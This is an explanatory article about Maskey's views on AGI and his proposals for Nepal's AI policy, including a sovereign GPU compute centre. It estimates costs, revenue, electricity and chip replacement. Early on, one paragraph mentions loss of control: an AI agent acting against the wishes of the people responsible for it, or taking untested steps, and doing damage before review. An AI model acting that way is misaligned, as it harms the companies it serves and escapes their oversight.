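Most of this progress came from the approach Maskey doubted. Companies trained much larger networks on much more data, then trained them further on problems whose answers a computer could check. His test therefore no longer distinguishes today's models from AGI, either because they are AGI or because discussing a book never required it. Many researchers would choose the second explanation, since discussing a book is only one of many things a human mind can do.

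Maskey's point about data has held up better. A model can now learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which he thought nobody knew how to achieve. But it must first be trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, whereas his child learned from far less.

In February 2024 Maskey described AGI to Republica as a system that could decide at once without prior information, and said it was "still in the process of research". He did not say whether existing methods would achieve it. In his December 2025 letter he wrote that AI should be "accessible, equitable, and safe", and promised an advisory board and tools to manage security, bias and risk. He also used the letter to announce new software for "autonomous enterprise AI".

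He does not appear to have publicly revised his 2019 position on AGI or discussed loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop it. Loss of control is now relevant to his own products, because an agent that acts for a company can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Fusemachines can measure how often a refund agent makes mistakes by giving it thousands of old cases. An agent that chooses its own steps towards a goal is much harder to test, because it may take a step that nobody thought to include in the test.

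## What he asks of Nepal's government

Maskey's main request to Nepal's government in 2023 was a computing device for every child. In 2026 he asked for a national centre full of AI chips, which he expected to cost at least $110 million.

### A device for every child

On 24 June 2023, Maskey gave the keynote at the Huawei MNC Digital Nepal Conclave, a technology conference in Kathmandu. According to Fusemachines, he asked for more investment in AI research, clear rules on AI and access to data, and curricula that the government, companies and colleges would agree on. He said the most important thing was for every child "in every corner" to have a device with an internet connection.

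This priority fits his history, since he had to use his aunt's computer as a boy. A child without a laptop can't follow any of the online courses Maskey recommends, though having one won't fix bad mathematics teaching.

He also pointed out that Nepal ranked 139th of 181 in the 2022 Government AI Readiness Index, which compares how prepared governments are to use AI. By 2024 it ranked 150th. Parag Shrestha, a Fusemachines executive, cited the later figure in an article for the Nepal Economic Forum and added that a low rank for the government does not mean the country lacks talented people.

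The government has since met part of the request for rules. The cabinet approved a National AI Policy in August 2025. By January 2026, Nepal had an AI Regulatory Council and had begun work on guidelines, according to Kantipur's *Nepal needs an AI policy that understands our environment, not like Europe's* (2026). But Chandan Goopta, an AI policy researcher, found serious weaknesses when reviewing the policy for Setopati. The council meets only twice a year, nine of its twelve members are government officials, and the policy has no budget of its own. It promises 5,000 skilled people within five years without defining "skilled", so the total could include civil servants who had attended a two-week workshop. Mohanty's *AI Governance in South Asia* (2026) found that none of the five countries it studied, including Nepal, had a separate AI law.

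There has been less progress on devices. In April 2026 a new government promised to make AI and digital literacy compulsory through Grade 12, but schools without computers will find them hard to teach.

### The case for a national AI factory

Maskey made his larger request in May 2026. In *Why Nepal must build a sovereign 'AI Factory'*, he calls for a national centre for compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics that do thousands of simple calculations at once. An "AI factory" is a data centre built around GPUs. It uses electricity and data to produce AI models and services, while an ordinary data centre mainly stores records and runs business software.

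Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Once the model is trained, its numbers are fixed, and running it means using them to translate a sentence or read an X-ray. Producing one answer takes little computing power, but serving millions of users, or running AI agents that work for hours, can still take a lot of chips.

Maskey first argues that because Nepal's institutions mostly use foreign models on foreign computers, other people control where sensitive data goes and whether the service continues. He wants "sovereign AI", meaning Nepali computing centres, local models, secure storage and national rules.

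A centre in Kathmandu would supply the computers, but not the models or the rules. It would protect a hospital if a foreign provider closed its account. But the GPUs would still come from abroad, and Nepal would need new ones every few years. Utsav Lamichhane, whom the Kathmandu Post describes as a doctoral student in machine learning and bioinformatics at the University of Georgia, warns in *Nepal's AI budget* that foreign chips running foreign models would be "old economics in new clothes". Storing records in Nepal would also give its officials easier access to them, and Maskey fears state surveillance.

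*AI is coming to Nepal either way*, a 2026 opinion article in The Kathmandu Post, suggests that a better test is whether Nepal can choose, govern and adapt the technology it buys. Nepal could do much of that with rented computers if it used models it could move between suppliers.

His second argument is that Nepal could earn more by selling compute over the internet than by exporting electricity, and would not be limited by power lines. Maskey writes that Nepali hydropower could run a data centre at 5 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 10 to 30 cents in the United States and 15 to 40 in Europe. Dileep Agrawal of WorldLink, Nepal's biggest internet provider, says selling compute would also avoid "arm twisting" by the neighbours who buy the power, according to Nepali Times' *How feasible for Nepal to get on data centre bandwagon?*. That advantage is limited because Nepal's internet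 connections also depend on India and China.

Maskey wants the state to invest first because he thinks the first big centre may be too large, slow and risky for private companies alone. He compares it to a road, which a government builds for the business it makes possible rather than for immediate profit. He expects private investment to follow once the centre exists.

### What 10 megawatts would earn

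Maskey's example is a 10-megawatt centre with 2,000 to 4,000 GPUs. He estimates that it would cost $110 million to $200 million to build and bring in $35 million to $80 million a year. A machine translation of the Nepali version, *Why should Nepal build a sovereign 'AI factory'?* (2026), gives the revenue as "$5 billion to $12 billion", but the currency should almost certainly be rupees.

A year has 8,760 hours, so 2,000 GPUs in constant use would supply about 17.5 million GPU-hours. The centre would have to charge $2.00 per GPU-hour to earn $35 million. The larger centre would have to charge $2.28. These rates are plausible, since specialist cloud firms charged roughly $2 to $3 an hour for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip in 2025. But no centre rents out every chip for every hour. At 60 percent use, the same rates would bring in only $21 million for the smaller centre and $48 million for the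 larger one.

Running at full power all year, the centre would use 87.6 million kilowatt-hours. That would cost $4.4 million to $7.0 million at Maskey's Nepali rates and $8.8 million to $26.3 million at his American ones. Running it in Nepal would save $4.4 million a year if both countries' prices were at the bottom of his ranges, and $19.3 million if both were at the top. The smaller saving is more realistic, because large American data centres usually pay industrial rates, which are near or below the bottom of his American range.

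Chips cost much more than that. The University of Utah paid $2.15 million for servers with 80 high-end GPUs, or about $27,000 per GPU, according to the SCI Institute's *U Supercharges AI Computing Power with New GPUs*. Texas A&M University bought a 760-GPU cluster for $45 million, or about $59,000 per GPU. Lamichhane expects a GPU to be obsolete within three or four years, and the table uses four.

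| | 2,000 GPUs | 4,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build (Maskey) | $110 million | $200 million |
| Yearly revenue at full use (Maskey) | $35 million | $80 million |
| Yearly revenue at 60% use | $21 million | $48 million |
| Yearly electricity at 5 to 8 cents | $4.4–7.0 million | $4.4–7.0 million |
| Yearly cost of replacing chips, at $27,000 each | $13 million | $27 million |
| Yearly cost of replacing chips, at $59,000 each | $30 million | $59 million |

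Even at the lower price, replacing the chips costs about three to six times as much as the realistic saving on electricity. A three-year life would raise the replacement cost by a third. Keeping the chips for five or six years, as some cloud companies do with servers, would lower it, but older chips usually rent for less. Maskey calls electricity the largest operating cost, which may be true of the monthly bills but leaves out chip replacement, the biggest expense.

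The centre's success therefore depends mostly on how much it is used. At full use, and with electricity as its only running cost, it would earn back its construction cost in about two and a half to four years. At 60 percent use, it would take between four and a half and eight years, by which time most of the chips would be due for replacement. Staff, repairs and interest would lengthen both estimates.

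Maskey is right that compute would bring in far more than exported electricity. Nepal sells power to Bangladesh at 6.4 cents per kilowatt-hour under a 2024 agreement, and at that price the centre's electricity would fetch $5.6 million a year. But much of the compute revenue would leave Nepal to pay for chips. At 60 percent use and the lower chip price, the smaller centre would have about $8 million left each year to pay for electricity, the building and staff, so Nepal might do about as well by selling the power. The larger centre would have about $21 million left, so the case for building it is much stronger.

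Foreign customers could also choose much bigger suppliers nearby. The Indian provider Yotta has more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Another Indian company has ordered 9,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, the Taipei Times (2026) reported in August. It also reported that demand from the largest technology companies was causing backlogs of several years. Nepal might have to wait a long time for its chips, and would then have to compete with companies that got theirs first.

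### The May 2026 budget

On 29 May 2026, Finance Minister Swarnim Wagle announced that Nepal would build its first "Sovereign AI Compute Centre" at Syuchatar, in Kathmandu. The government would buy thousands of GPUs and offer subsidised compute to AI businesses and startups, according to Kantipur's *Government announces to usher Nepal into the AI era* (2026). Wagle also announced fellowships to bring at least 15 Nepali AI researchers back from abroad and a "Motherland Fund" to invest in strategic projects, including AI factories.

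The plan is close to what Maskey asked for, but there is no evidence that he caused it. The Nepali version of his article came out only four days before the budget, and the government had already promised on 14 April that Nepal would export AI and computing power within five years. He was also not the first to propose such a centre. The company Oorja World presented a plan for a cluster of AI data centres at a conference in April, according to B360's *TSN hosts AI Summit Nepal 2026* (2026).

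It is unclear how the government will pay. The budget gave Rs 4 billion to science and technology, according to Ratopati's *Nepal Aims for Knowledge-Based Economy with AI Focus*. That is about $26 million, less than a quarter of Maskey's lowest cost estimate for a 10-megawatt centre. The Motherland Fund could supply more. Lamichhane writes that the fund will draw on the country's reserves, and objects that a power station brings in money for decades while GPUs soon have to be imported again.

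He also wants the government to decide what the centre is for. He would welcome an efficient centre that ran existing models for hospitals and farmers under Nepali law, but he thinks "thousands of GPUs" sounds like an attempt to compete in training the most advanced models. Nepal would lose that competition. A few thousand GPUs could still adapt an existing model to Nepali or Maithili, which would be much more useful to Nepal and which foreign companies may neglect. Maskey includes local models in his article but does not say how much of the centre's time should go to training them.

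### Electricity in winter

Nepal's rivers run high in the monsoon and low in the dry months. Nepali Times reports that the country can generate 4,400 megawatts and wastes up to 1,000 during the monsoon, but runs short in the dry season. On the day of the budget, Ananda Raj Khanal, an information technology expert, warned that AI centres need electricity round the clock while Nepal has to import it in winter (Baral, 2026, *Government's announcement to build AI factory and compute center*). Lamichhane makes the same objection. Maskey's article does not mention these seasonal differences in supply.

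This cost is manageable for one 10-megawatt centre, which would use about a hundredth of the power that Nepal wastes at the monsoon peak. If electricity cost 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour for half the year, the bill would rise by $2.2 million. Shutting down for the winter would be much worse, because expensive chips would sit idle for months. At 100 megawatts, the size Maskey discusses next, the extra winter cost would be about $22 million. Using Indian power would also weaken the claim to be clean, since India generates most of its electricity from coal.

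Khanal likes the Syuchatar site because the state electricity company already has a substation and a data centre there. Nepal News' *Decentralizing Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adds that the government owns the land. But it warns that an earthquake could cut the power and damage the building, and calls for a second centre elsewhere. Lamichhane would rather build outside the earthquake-prone valley.

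People who live near data centres may also object. For *Nepal wants to become a data centre hub*, Chand (2026) visited people living beside a telephone company's data centre in Lalitpur, who complained of noise and diesel smoke. Some said they had been told it would be a warehouse. Environment ministry officials admitted that Nepal's rules do not yet cover data centres. Maskey asks for careful planning to limit ecological damage, but no law requires builders to do it.

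### Should the state build it?

Shailendra Raj Giri, president of AI Association Nepal, told Baral that the government's existing data centres do not work properly. He wants a public-private partnership in which skilled technicians run the AI factory. Maskey could accept this, since he asks for "government backed investment" and does not insist that officials manage the centre.

His comparison with roads is weaker. A road lasts for decades and nobody can rent one from abroad, but anyone with an internet connection can rent a GPU in another country. The comparison works better for the building, the power supply and the fibre-optic cables. The state could pay for those and leave private companies to buy the chips and bear the risk that they become outdated.

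Private companies have also started without waiting for the state. On 3 July 2026 the Kathmandu company DataHub launched YetiCloud.AI, which rents out Nvidia GPUs in Nepal for rupees. *YetiCloud.AI launched to enable access to NVIDIA GPUs in Nepal* (Dinesh, 2026) does not give the number of GPUs. Maskey may still be right about large centres. One data centre now planned in Nepal will start at 240 kilowatts, according to NepaliTelecom, about a fortieth of the size he proposes.

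Mohanty describes another model, in which India's government makes more than 38,000 GPUs available to startups and researchers at subsidised rates through approved private providers, without buying the chips itself. Nepal could try this on a small scale. At $2 an hour, $5 million would pay for 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about 285 GPUs running all year. If Nepali universities and startups used all of it, the government would have good evidence that a larger centre would be busy. If they didn't, it would have learned that without spending $110 million.

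This approach would do less for Nepal's sovereignty if the GPUs were abroad, and it would not test whether Nepal can export compute. Dipta Shah, an infrastructure adviser, told Chand that Nepal needs one facility to test whether cheap cooling and clean power make up for the extra cost of building in an earthquake zone.

Maskey may have a commercial interest in these proposals, because Fusemachines could benefit from subsidised compute and from government contracts for the services that run on it. His colleague Shrestha has also called for better AI infrastructure and partnerships between government and industry. Maskey does not ask for anything for the company in his article, and many Nepali firms would benefit in the same way. Still, his possible interest is a good reason for the government to get its revenue forecast from someone else.

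### People or chips?

Lamichhane's strongest objection is that Nepal lacks people more than hardware. He calls the 15 fellowships a kind gesture but "not a workforce". Giri also thinks the plan neglects training, especially for new graduates. Shankar Khatiwada, a researcher at Tribhuvan University, told Ratopati that earlier governments had also brought researchers home, and that they "faced misery".

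Maskey does not appear to have replied to these critics. He writes in his article that a national centre would attract talent, and he has argued for training for years, so he would probably agree that Nepal needs both. But the money could also pay for a lot of education. At the costs he gave for the AI Fellowship in 2018, the price of one $27,000 GPU would train at least 13 fellows. At $100 each, $110 million would buy 1.1 million of the devices he wanted for children in 2023. Educating children would not produce any revenue for years, but the chips would be obsolete before most of those children left school.

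### A second plan, in the mountains

There seems to be no public report of construction at Syuchatar since the budget. In December 2026 the government proposed a different plan, to build two AI data centres in the high valleys of Rolwaling and Manang, where cold air would help cool the machines. Each would grow in stages to between 40 and 55 megawatts, and together they would cost Rs 50 billion (about $328 million), according to Peoples' Review's *Nepal plans Rs 50 billion AI data centres in Himalayas* (2026).

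That works out at $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, compared with $11 million to $20 million in Maskey's article. Cheap land and cold air can't explain so large a difference, so the price probably leaves out most of the GPUs. If so, the plan may be closer to the arrangement that suits Nepal best, in which the state helps to provide buildings and power and customers bring their own chips. But the centres would need reliable fibre-optic connections in remote valleys, and glacial floods are a danger in the mountains. One in 2025 put the Rasuwagadhi hydropower plant out of action for months, and Tsho Rolpa, one of Nepal's largest glacial lakes, lies at the head of the Rolwaling valley.
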